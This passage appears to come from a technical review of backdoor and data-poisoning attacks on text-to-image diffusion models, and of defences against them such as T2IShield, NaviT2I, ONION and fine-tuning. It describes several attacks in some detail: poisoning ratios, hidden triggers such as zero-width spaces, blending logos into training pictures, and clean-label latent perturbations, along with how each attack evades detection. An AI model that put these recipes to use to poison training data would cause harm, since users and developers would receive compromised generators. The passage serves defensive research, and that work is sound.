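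Most of the increase on ImageNette comes from garbage trucks with a patch, a combination the training data never contained. Guidance may explain part of this. In the training data, patches and garbage trucks both occur only under the garbage truck caption, so each distinguishes that caption from the rest. Guidance amplifies the caption's effect on the network's prediction, which would push a picture towards containing both a truck and a patch. Pan and colleagues did find that a higher guidance scale produced more patches, especially at high poisoning ratios.

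At a poisoning ratio of 1 per cent, most patched pictures showed the right object, but from about 5 per cent upwards, most showed the wrong one. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and attribute it to the growing influence of the wrong captions. The shift also fits the difference between constant and variable targets. The few poisoned pictures at 1 per cent show nine kinds of object but always the same patch, so the patch is easier to learn. An attacker who only wants a patch would prefer the low ratio, because the pictures usually still show the object the user asked for.

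The attack hardly affected prompts for the other classes. On ImageNette, FID was 22.91 for a normally trained model and 22.88 or 22.94 for the poisoned ones, depending on the patch.

### Using the generator to inspect its training data

If a poisoned generator reproduces the patch more often than its training data contains it, a defender can look for the patch in generated pictures. Pan and colleagues tested this with three detectors from research on image classifiers. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

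All the detectors did better on the generated pictures, but by very different amounts. For the faint Hello Kitty in ImageNette at 5 per cent poisoning, the Cognitive Distillation detector's score rose from 0.561 on the training set to 0.766 on generated pictures. For the black and white square, it rose only from 0.956 to 0.970. The method therefore helps most with a pattern that is hard to find directly. It requires a full training run, which took about 24 hours on four graphics processors in these experiments. It can show that a dataset is poisoned without identifying the poisoned examples, so the defender still has to find and remove them.

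Pan and colleagues also suggest training image classifiers on the generated pictures instead of the poisoned originals. At 1 per cent poisoning with the square, this cut the attack's success rate against an ImageNette classifier from 87.1 to 0.65 per cent, because the generator had mostly put patches on correctly labelled objects. At 5 per cent poisoning, the attack still succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time.

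### The retest with realistic captions

Lin and colleagues included the method in their benchmark as BiBadDiff, and it performed poorly. The table compares it with BadT2I's patch attack.

| Measure | BiBadDiff | BadT2I patch |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures with the patch (ASR, %) | 34.1 | 99.6 |
| Other content preserved in triggered pictures (PSR, %) | 25.7 | 89.7 |
| Requested content present on clean prompts (ACC, %) | 19.5 | 84.5 |
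| FID on clean prompts | 105.2 | 21.3 |
| Poisoned pictures used | 850 | 500 |
| Hours to train | 17.3 | 7.0 |

They attribute the difference to Pan and colleagues' use of a simple caption template and a small classification dataset, whereas the benchmark uses longer and more practical descriptions. They conclude that poisoning a small part of the data, as BadNets does, is less effective under realistic conditions.

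The scores on clean prompts suggest a different problem, because a model that draws only a fifth of what those prompts describe is broken whether or not it has a backdoor. Lin and colleagues name a subset of LAION as the training data for most of their text-to-image attacks, but the number of poisoned pictures suggests that they may have used ImageNette here. It has about 9,500 training pictures, of which some 8,500 don't show garbage trucks, and a tenth of those is 850. If they followed the original recipe, they fine-tuned the model on ten kinds of object with ten captions and then tested it on full sentences about everyday scenes. Fine-tuning on such a narrow set could ruin a generator even without poisoned pictures.

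A model fine-tuned on the same pictures without patches or wrong captions would settle the question, but the benchmark doesn't report one. The benchmark's result is good evidence that this recipe doesn't transfer to ordinary prompts. It is weaker evidence against data poisoning in general, because plain poisoning with realistic captions also planted a patch in Zhai and colleagues' ablation, though less exactly than their full method did.

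### Captions that match their pictures

Clean-label poisoning avoids mismatches that anyone checking the dataset could find, such as a church captioned as a garbage truck. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, distinguish clean-label from dirty-label attacks by where the altered examples come from. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes examples from other classes and relabels them as the target class, while in a clean-label attack the examples already belong to that class. Clean-label attacks are generally harder because the content of each example already predicts its label, so the model is less likely to learn the trigger.

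This difficulty matters less for a patch in a generated picture, because a generator has to reproduce the whole picture, including parts that the caption doesn't explain. Pan and colleagues ran a clean-label version of their attack on ImageNette. The patch again appeared more often than in the training data, and every generated picture matched its prompt. They consider the effect too weak to count as poisoning in the classical sense, and suggest using it to watermark a model. But an attacker with a pixel-level target wants this kind of output, such as a correct garbage truck with an emblem in the corner.

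The patch remains visible in the training pictures. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, published at the CVPR conference in 2026, describes an attack that also hides the change to the picture. Its abstract calls the method the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, which is true only if Pan and colleagues' test is not counted. The details and figures below come second-hand from Paper Notes' summary of the same title (2026).

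The attacker starts with a harmless picture and a picture of the target, such as tableware and a handgun, and encodes both as latents, $z_s$ and $z_t$. A small change $\delta$ then moves the harmless latent towards the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\,\lVert z_s+\delta-z_t\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.10$$

Under the condition, no number in the latent may change by more than 0.10. If a number is 0.8 in the harmless latent and −0.6 in the target's, it becomes 0.7. The decoder turns the altered latent into a picture that looks almost the same as the original.

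The trigger combines a synonym with a sentence structure, so "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" becomes "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". For every poisoned example, the attacker adds three clean pictures whose captions contain the synonym but not the structure, and three with the reverse. These serve the same purpose as the partial phrases in BadT2I's "I love diffusion" test. Without these clean examples, either half of the trigger alone activated the backdoor in more than 80 per cent of cases. Adding them cut the rates to 1.9 per cent for the synonym and 4.7 per cent for the structure.

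After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on 50 poisoned pictures, 300 of these additional examples and 3,300 clean pictures, human judges found the target in an average of 97.2 per cent of its triggered pictures across three targets. Three annotators checked the 50 poisoned pictures and 150 clean ones and noticed no mismatch. In one of the three tests, two dirty-label attacks succeeded slightly more often, at 97.8 and 99.9 per cent, but a content filter flagged all their poisoned pictures and none of those from the clean-label attack.

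It is unclear why this works so well. In the example above, 93 per cent of the distance to the target remains after the change, so the ordinary loss should mostly teach the model to draw tableware. Guidance might enlarge the small shift during generation, but this is a guess, and an independent replication would be valuable. The attack is also fragile, since adding a little random noise to the pictures stopped it almost completely, though the noise left them visibly grainy.

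All three targets (a nude woman, a handgun and a skeleton) change the subject of the picture. It is unknown whether the same method could plant an exact emblem in a corner. The established ways of planting a patch through data put a visible patch in the training pictures. An attacker could hide the patch as a faint pattern, as Zhao and colleagues did with their bit strings, but the model would then probably reproduce a faint pattern.

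### Logos that need no trigger

An attacker can also leave the pattern visible and make it look as if it belongs. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blend a logo into training pictures, for example on a backpack, and leave the captions unchanged. The idea came from a test in which they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they then gave the model plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture.

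Their program first teaches SDXL to draw the logo from a few reference pictures. It then adds a little noise to a training picture and has the model denoise it with the prompt "[V] logo pasted on it", repeating this until a logo appears. The model presumably puts the logo in a natural place. A detector finds that place, and the program repaints only that area of the original picture, in the same style. Finally, it enlarges the area and sharpens the logo's details so that a model trained on the picture can learn them.

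Jang and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 original pictures and asked which were suitable for training. The participants rejected few of the pictures with blended logos but easily spotted logos pasted at random. GPT-4o rejected pictures with blended logos about as often as it wrongly rejected original ones. It did better when it received several pictures together and could detect the repeated logo.

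The table shows how often the logo appeared in pictures from SDXL after fine-tuning on a set of high-quality pictures made with Midjourney. The results without a trigger are averages over eight invented logos. In the other tests, the attacker either added "4K, high quality" to the captions of altered pictures or altered only pictures of backpacks.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger (%) | "4K, high quality" (%) | "Backpack" (%) |
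|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 5% | not reported | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| 10% | not reported | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 65.0 | 78.5 |
| 50% | 25.6 | not reported | not reported |
| 100% | 45.0 | not reported | not reported |

With a trigger, altering 5 per cent of the pictures worked as well as altering the whole dataset without one. The formula for $p_t$ suggests why. If only altered pictures have "4K, high quality" in their captions, then every training picture with that phrase contains the logo, however few there are. The number of altered pictures still matters, since the same phrase had only a 6.5 per cent success rate when 1 per cent of the pictures were altered.

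These logos, like those in Braun and colleagues' attack, fall between the pixel level and the object level. Jang and colleagues chose logos that SDXL couldn't draw, so the attacker has to supply the design as an image. Because the model determines where the logo goes, they count successes with a logo detector instead of comparing a fixed corner with the original. The version without a trigger isn't strictly a backdoor, because it affects the output for clean prompts, which a backdoor is supposed to leave unchanged. It relies on the user not noticing or not minding a logo on a backpack.

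The logo without a trigger appeared roughly half as often in the generated pictures as in the training pictures, whereas Pan and colleagues' patch appeared more often in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. This may be because the patch is the same block of pixels every time, while the logo changes with its surroundings. But the contrast is only suggestive, because the models and datasets also differ and a detector can miss a small or restyled logo.

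Other attacks also use training data alone to target objects or fixed images. Jang and colleagues mention Nightshade, which makes a model draw a cat when asked for a dog, and SilentBadDiffusion, which spreads pieces of a copyrighted picture over many training examples so that the model can reassemble it. Blended logos can also spread further than the attacker planned. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures from a poisoned one, the second model drew the logo too.

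### The price of not controlling the training

Pan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what an attacker loses, in a smaller comparison they ran against BadT2I. Both attacks used the 500 cat and dog pictures that Zhai and colleagues had released, and both aimed to produce both a cat and a patch when the prompt asked for a dog.

| Attack | Poisoning ratio (%) | Patch with the wrong animal (%) | Patch with the right animal (%) | Patch in total (%) | FID |
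|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 10 | 11.6 | 26.8 | 38.4 | 13.2 |
| Data alone | 10 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 14.9 |
| BadT2I | 50 | 58.4 | 29.2 | 87.6 | 13.1 |
| Data alone | 50 | 53.2 | 22.8 | 76.0 | 15.2 |

When the attacker could not control the training loss, the patch appeared 12 to 14 points less often and FID was about two points worse. This drop in frequency is far smaller than the 65-point gap in the benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because BadT2I also had a secret text trigger, while the other attack used the plain caption "A photo of a dog".

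The same table can be used to compare patches with objects, because both were taught in one training run. In every row, the patch appeared more often than the patch and the wrong animal together. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the wrong animal appeared without a patch, but in the ImageNette test only 0.5 per cent of the pictures had a wrong object and no patch. The patch's advantage over the swapped object therefore doesn't seem to depend on BadT2I's separate training methods.

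A low poisoning ratio probably hinders a data-only attacker more than the missing loss term does. In the table, reducing the ratio from 50 to 10 per cent cut the patch's success by about 50 points for both attacks. An attacker who publishes a whole fine-tuning dataset can choose any ratio, but one who adds pictures to a collection of a billion would need ten million to reach 1 per cent. The number of poisoned pictures may matter as well as their share, and in small training runs it can be modest, as with the 100 altered pictures in Braun and colleagues' attack.

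A data-only attacker also has to guess which model the victim will train. The attacker can test the attack on an open model, but the result may not carry over to the victim's model. Jang and colleagues put a logo in every training picture, with no trigger, and found it in 45.0 per cent of pictures from SDXL, 27.6 per cent from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 23.9 per cent from FLUX. They warn against comparing the models directly because their designs and picture sizes differ, but a data-only attacker can't control those differences.

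## What gives each level away, and what removes it

A defender can look for a backdoor in a generator's pictures or in the calculations that produce them. They can also clean each prompt before the model receives it, or try to repair the model's weights. The traces in the pictures and calculations depend on the backdoor's target, because adding a patch (pixel), inserting a cat (object) and switching to watercolour (style) each change different things. How well cleaning the prompt works depends mostly on the trigger.

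### What a viewer notices

A patch is the easiest target to notice. Ordinary failures don't put the same landscape in the same corner of two different dog pictures, so comparing two triggered pictures practically rules out chance. One picture may be enough, since people in the study by Jang and colleagues easily spotted logos pasted at random onto training pictures.

A swapped object can pass for an ordinary mistake, because generators make many mistakes without a backdoor. The patch model in BackdoorDM left out about a seventh of the requested content even on clean prompts. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat will probably assume the model made an error and try again. BadT2I's object attack fails to make the swap in a third to more than half of triggered pictures, so the next picture may well show a dog, which helps to hide the attack.

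Repeating the prompt would eventually reveal the swap. Suppose a clean model draws a cat for one dog prompt in 100, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. If the swap works 65.8 per cent of the time, a single cat raises the odds of a trigger to about 1 to 150, and three cats in a row from the same text raise them to about 28 to 1. The second figure is too high, because some clean prompts produce the wrong animal every time. The user also has to resubmit the exact text, since retyping it would drop an invisible trigger.

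An imposed style is probably even less suspicious. Most prompts leave the style open, so a black and white photograph of a dog correctly answers a request for a dog. A watercolour is more suspicious if the prompt specified a photograph. Neither BadT2I nor BackdoorDM tested how often people notice each target, so this ranking is a judgement.

A program that checks pictures against their prompts would detect object backdoors more easily than patches. GPT-4o found 89.7 per cent of the other requested content in the patch model's triggered pictures, so a program that checked only for requested content would pass most of them despite the visible emblem. It would reject a picture with a cat in place of the requested dog. To catch the patch, it would have to look for content the prompt didn't request, and every picture contains plenty of that.

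A service that stores its pictures could find a patch by averaging them. Let $q$ be the share of pictures that contain the patch, $d$ the difference at one pixel between the patch and the average clean picture, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that pixel's values. In an average of $N$ pictures, the patch shifts the pixel by $qd$, while chance moves it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If $d$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.25 and one picture in a hundred has the patch, the two effects are equal at 10,000 pictures. At 90,000, the shift is three times the chance variation. The same average could reveal a constant pattern too faint to see in a single picture. A swapped cat would leave only a blur in the average because it appears in a different place each time.

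### When the words' attention maps look alike

A defender who can inspect the running model can also examine its cross-attention weights, which map the image regions that each prompt token influences. BadT2I's maps show where the trigger acts for each kind of target, but they are informative only to someone who already knows which token is the trigger, and a detector has to work without that knowledge.

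Wang and colleagues, in *T2IShield*, base their detector on a side effect they call assimilation. In a clean model, "dog" and "field" have different maps because they describe different parts of the picture. In some backdoored models, the trigger makes the other tokens' maps resemble one another. One of their two tests, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation, measures how far the maps are from their average:

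$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i-\bar M\rVert_F$$

Here $M_i$ is the map of token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average of all $L$ maps, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A prompt with an unusually low $F$ is suspicious.

For example, suppose a picture is divided into four regions, and the maps of three words are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for "dog", (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for "umbrella" and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) for "field". Their average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and $F$ is about 0.45. If a trigger gave all three words the same map, $F$ would be zero.

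The second test, Covariance Discriminant Analysis, also measures how the maps vary together, then uses a linear classifier on their covariance to separate clean prompts from triggered ones. Covariance retains finer detail than a single distance, but the classifier needs examples of both clean and triggered prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on Rickrolling and the text-triggered version of VillanDiffusion, two attacks that can replace the whole picture. They report an F1 score of 88.9 per cent for detecting triggered prompts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are triggered, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags.

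A detector can score well on a test set and still raise too many false alarms for a public service. Suppose its precision and recall are both 88.9 per cent on a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. It then wrongly flags about 11 per cent of clean prompts. If a service receives a million prompts and a thousand of them contain the trigger, the detector catches 889 of the thousand and wrongly flags about 111,000 clean prompts. The service could use the detector to select prompts for a closer check, but it couldn't reject every flagged prompt.

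Assimilation also depends on the target. Lin and colleagues found it clearly in the text-triggered VillanDiffusion attack, whose target is a fixed image, but not in EvilEdit's object swap. The fixed image contains no dog or field that corresponds to the words in the prompt, so one would expect the words' maps to differ little. EvilEdit's swap leaves the rest of the scene in place, so the model still has to place the zebra and draw a background around it, and the maps should differ more.

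A successful object or style backdoor makes the model do what a clean copy would do for a different prompt. The attention maps can therefore look normal, and a detector that flags only strange maps would then miss the backdoor. To catch it, the detector would have to check whether the maps match the prompt the user wrote.

A patch should have little effect on $F$. Suppose the words' maps become identical inside the patch, which covers a sixteenth of the picture, and stay normal everywhere else. If the differences between maps were originally spread evenly across the picture, the sum of squares falls by a sixteenth and its square root by about 3 per cent. $F$ almost certainly varies by more than that between ordinary prompts. The trigger's own map, concentrated in one corner, would also differ from the others and push $F$ up.

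A detector for patches could use that corner map by comparing prompts that share a token and checking whether the token always influences the same region, whatever the prompts describe. The region that "dog" influences should vary, because a dog can appear anywhere in a picture. The detector would have to allow for clean tokens such as "sky", which mostly influences the top of the picture.

### The effect of one token on the network

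Another approach measures how much each token changes the calculation. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, developed a detector of this kind called NaviT2I. (Three of them also worked on BadT2I.) It examines neuron activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce, early in generation. In outline, the effect of token $i$ is

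$$\delta_i = \lVert A(y)-A(y_{\setminus i})\rVert$$

where $A(y)$ contains the activations for the prompt $y$, and $y_{\setminus i}$ is the same prompt with token $i$ masked. A token that changes the activations far more than the rest may be a trigger.

This measure can work where assimilation fails. In a clean model, masking "beautiful" in "beautiful cat" should make little difference. In EvilEdit's model, masking it turns a zebra back into a cat. The attention maps with and without the mask may each look normal, but they differ far more than they should for such a word. The same reasoning applies to BadT2I's zero-width space, which should have almost no effect but can add an emblem, swap an animal or remove all the colour.

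The early steps suit a detector because the model has not yet done much computation on the picture, and most triggers have to take effect during these steps. For example, the model has to determine whether the animal is a dog or a cat before it generates the details.

Checking only the first steps also saves time. A sampler that takes 50 steps with guidance evaluates the network 100 times. If the detector needs one evaluation for the full prompt and one for each masked token, checking a 12-token prompt takes 13 evaluations. A service could therefore run the check before it generates the picture, with modest extra computation.

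Zhai and colleagues' supplement (2025) lists attacks with several kinds of target, including a fixed picture of a hacker triggered by "mignneko", EvilEdit's cat-to-zebra swap, and the personalisation attack with a chow chow. The detector's developers also used the published BadT2I model with the landscape patch and the zero-width space, so their tests cover pixel-level backdoors as well as objects and whole images. Some additional tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from a different source, Flickr.

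Zhai, Li and colleagues report that NaviT2I is clearly more accurate and faster than earlier detectors. They say it works on U-Net models and on the diffusion transformers in many newer generators, and that it remained effective when they considered attackers who adapt to the defence. These are the developers' own results, but the range of targets makes them more relevant to a comparison of levels than tests on whole-image attacks alone.

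The size of the target could still matter. A patch changes a sixteenth of the positions in the latent, while a style changes all of them, so the patch's trigger may have a smaller total effect on the activations. An ordinary content word can affect a larger area than the patch does. The trigger would then stand out only if the detector compares each token's effect with the effect expected of that token. For example, a zero-width space should have little effect, so one with as much effect as a noun would be suspicious.

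A backdoor that acts late should be harder to detect this way. SleeperMark's trigger, for example, adds its hidden message only towards the end of generation, so a measurement in the first few steps should show almost no effect. An attacker can't easily make a visible emblem appear that late.

Triggers that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence, such as SemBD's, are also hard to detect by removing words. Removing a subject or an action changes the picture a lot even in a clean model, so a large change is weak evidence of a backdoor.

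### Comparing neighbouring steps

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes a defence that compares the network's predictions of the noise in the latent at adjacent denoising steps. Its detector treats unusual patterns in the consistency of these predictions as signs of a backdoor and identifies the steps where they occur. A second module then uses those steps to correct the model's generation path. Defenders don't need to know the trigger, so they can skip the search through possible characters and phrases.

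*Backdoor Sentinel* reports that its defence raised average detection accuracy by 11 per cent over the methods it was compared with, and disabled 98.5 per cent of triggered samples on average across five attack scenarios. An average over attacks can hide a weak result for one target, most obviously a backdoor whose internal calculation closely follows a clean model's. A fixed-image or patch backdoor makes the network produce something that the prompt alone wouldn't lead to. BadT2I's object and style losses instead train the network to copy a clean teacher's prediction at every noise level. If the copy were perfect, the predictions at neighbouring steps would be as consistent as the teacher's.

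In practice the copy is imperfect, as the low success rates for objects show, and those imperfections may make the backdoor detectable. If so, training a better object backdoor would also make it harder to detect, whereas reproducing a pixel patch more exactly would still leave a patch to detect.

### Deleting words that don't fit

A defence that cleans the prompt needs no access to the model. Zhai and colleagues tested one called ONION on BadT2I's landscape patch, with a zero-width space as the trigger. ONION uses a language model to calculate the prompt's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, then recalculates it with each word removed in turn. If removing a word makes the text much more likely, ONION deletes that word as a possible trigger.

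A setting called the bar determines how readily ONION deletes words. At −100, ONION deletes a word only if removing it lowers the text's perplexity by at least 100. At 0, it deletes any word whose removal doesn't raise the perplexity.

| Setting | Triggered pictures with the patch (%) | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No ONION | 97.8 | 13.00 |
| Bar at −100 | 82.2 | 14.56 |
| Bar at −50 | 65.7 | 17.69 |
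| Bar at 0 | 17.8 | 18.86 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that ONION can't defend against BadT2I without making the generator much worse. The generator gets worse because ONION also deletes harmless words from clean prompts. For example, in the prompt about a dog in an "opened overturned umbrella", "overturned" is unusual, so removing it could easily lower the perplexity, even though the user wanted an overturned umbrella.

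FID may understate this damage, because a good picture of a dog beside an upright umbrella barely worsens the score, even if it lacks a detail the prompt requested. A measure of requested content, such as the benchmark's accuracy score, would count the omission.

The table also shows that moderate settings are a poor compromise. Raising the bar from −100 to −50 worsened FID by about three points and reduced the patch's success rate by 16.5 points. Raising it from −50 to 0 worsened FID by another 1.2 points and reduced the success rate by almost 48 points. Someone who accepts the quality loss at −50 might as well use 0, which adds most of the protection with little further loss.

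ONION was tested only on the patch, but its deletions don't depend on what the model would draw, so the results should carry over roughly to other targets with the same trigger. At the strongest setting, ONION cut the patch's success rate to 18 per cent of its original value. At the same ratio, the dog-to-cat swap's success rate would fall from 65.8 per cent to about 12, and the black and white style's from 75.7 per cent to about 14. ONION might do slightly better against the swap, since it could also delete the word "dog".

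The choice of trigger makes the trade-off look worse than it has to be. A program can strip zero-width spaces from every prompt without deleting any words, and English prompts would lose nothing. Look-alike letters need a slightly more careful filter that leaves Russian and Greek prompts intact. A language model is more useful against a rare token such as "zshq", but "I love diffusion" is harder for it to detect because the phrase is good English made of common words.

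### Rewording the prompt

In textual perturbation, the defender makes small edits to the prompt that preserve its meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms, without trying to identify which part is suspicious. The edits are meant to break the trigger while still letting the model draw what the user requested. Lin and colleagues include this method in BackdoorDM as the defence against triggers in text, alongside TERD for triggers in noise.

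Whether synonym replacement works depends on how closely the prompt must match the trigger. If the defender replaces each word with a probability of 30 per cent, a trigger hidden in one word survives 70 per cent of the time. A three-word phrase survives intact only 34 per cent of the time, because all three words have to stay. A zero-width space isn't a word, so synonym replacement may leave it in place unless the program rewrites the whole prompt.

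Rewording the prompt should easily disable the sentence-structure trigger, but not SemBD's, which works in any wording. Replacing the target word with a synonym may also fail to prevent an object swap. If the defender changes "dog" to "puppy" but the zero-width space survives, BadT2I's model may draw a kitten.

Stronger rewording protects better but gives the user less control over the picture. A program could replace the caption with one that differs more in meaning but should produce a similar picture, and add a few unobtrusive details. A casual user may accept this, but a designer who chose every word of the prompt would probably notice. Stronger rewording also helps less against a patch attack, because the emblem depends only on the trigger and not on the words that describe the scene.

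### Fine-tuning after the attack

A user's ordinary fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor by accident. Zhai and colleagues tested this with the landscape patch. They trained the backdoor for 4,000 steps, then fine-tuned the model for up to 10,000 more on ordinary pictures and captions from LAION-Aesthetics. At the end, the mean squared error between the intended and generated patch was 0.068, which they describe as low. They conclude that the backdoor is robust to normal fine-tuning.

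The backdoor clearly survived, but an error of 0.068 means the model doesn't copy the patch very accurately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 26 per cent of the range. The average could also include complete failures. If an intact patch has an error of 0.0087, the value from the benchmark, and a corner without the patch has an error of 0.15, an average of 0.068 would mean that about two pictures in five had lost the patch entirely. This is only a rough check, because the two papers may scale their pixels differently. Zhai and colleagues don't report a success rate for the fine-tuned model, which would show how often the patch was lost.

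The mathematics of training explains why the backdoor doesn't disappear. Consider one matrix $W$ that turns text vectors into keys or values. A training step on a token with vector $u$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\,g u^{T}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The output for the trigger, with vector $c_{tr}$, then changes by

$$-\eta\,g\,(u\cdot c_{tr})$$

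If the trigger's vector overlaps little with those of ordinary words, ordinary captions barely affect how the network responds to the trigger. Changes elsewhere in the network can still disturb the patch, which may explain why its quality gradually declines.

The same argument applies to object and style backdoors, because the formula doesn't include the target. Fine-tuning on many pictures of dogs might weaken a dog-to-cat swap a little faster, since the trigger would have to override a stronger response to "dog". Zhai and colleagues tested persistence only for the patch, so both predictions are untested.

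They also tested fine-tuning that includes the trigger. One version put it at the beginning of some captions, where the attack had put it, and left the pictures unpatched. Another inserted it at random positions. They added the trigger to each caption with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5.

With the trigger at the beginning of the caption, the error rose rapidly to the level of a clean model, so the backdoor was gone. With random positions, the error rose more slowly. Putting the trigger at the beginning reverses the attack by pairing the trigger with normal pictures until the network stops responding to it. Random positions are less efficient partly because they seldom match the original one. A 12-word caption has 13 places for the trigger, so even with a 0.5 probability of adding it to each caption, only about 4 per cent of captions have it at the front.

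A defender who doesn't know the trigger could train the model to ignore many candidates at once. CLIP's tokeniser has about 49,000 tokens, and 10,000 training steps with batches of 16 use 160,000 captions, so each token could appear at the front of about three captions. That may be too few, and teaching the model to ignore an ordinary word such as "cat" at the front of a prompt would also damage it. Limiting the list to rare tokens, emojis and invisible characters would be safer and allow more repetitions. It wouldn't cover phrases, since there are more than two billion possible pairs of tokens. This plan needs testing, but it suggests that the rare tokens in BadT2I's three-backdoor model would be easier to remove than "I love diffusion".

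### Finding the trigger and editing it out

Zhai and colleagues conclude that recovering the trigger and its position is a promising defence. Elijah and TERD mathematically reconstruct triggers in the starting noise. T2IShield looks for a text trigger by splitting a prompt that its detector has flagged.

The method finds the trigger by binary search. The program divides the prompt in half and generates a picture from each half. If one half still produces the target, the trigger must be in that half, and the program divides that half again. A prompt of 16 words needs four rounds. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 86.4 per cent for locating the trigger.

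The search assumes that the half with the trigger still generates the target. That is reasonable for a fixed image, which appears whatever the rest of the prompt describes, and it should also hold for a patch with a one-character trigger. An object swap can break the assumption because it needs both the trigger and the word for the object being replaced. If the trigger is at the beginning of the prompt and "dog" is near the end, they land in different halves, so neither half produces the swap and the search cannot continue. The same happens when the program cuts "beautiful cat" between the two words.

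After locating the trigger, T2IShield applies existing concept-editing methods, which change a model's response to chosen text. For example, a defender can use EvilEdit's formula to make the trigger act like an empty prompt, by replacing the attacker's target vector with the empty prompt's text vector.

Editing the model so that a trigger produces harmless keys and values should, in principle, work against every kind of target, whether a patch or an object. Text has no other route into Stable Diffusion's denoising network. The edit is incomplete, however, because CLIP's encoder reads left to right, so the words after the trigger still carry some trace of it into the network.

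Wang and colleagues report that T2IShield disabled 99 per cent of triggered samples. In the February 2025 version of the benchmark, Lin and colleagues report a much less encouraging result for object backdoors. They list reductions after T2IShield's repair that would bring the success rate, the preservation rate and the accuracy on clean prompts to zero. Taken literally, these figures mean that the repaired models drew neither the target nor anything else the prompts described.

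As with EvilEdit, the repair also shifts words whose vectors overlap with the trigger's, which could do serious damage. But a score of exactly zero is hard to believe, because even a generator that ignored its prompts would sometimes include a person or a table by luck, and BiBadDiff's broken model still drew 19.5 per cent of the requested content. Blank pictures or a mistake in the results table would explain the zeros better. The result is a reason to test the model on clean prompts after any repair, but it is weak evidence about how much damage T2IShield normally does.

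Lin and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025, so the February figures may not be final. The February version measures how well patch and style attacks work but contains no defence results for either. A useful test for patches would apply the edit to BadT2I's published model, count how often the emblem still appears, and run the same questions on clean prompts before and after the edit.
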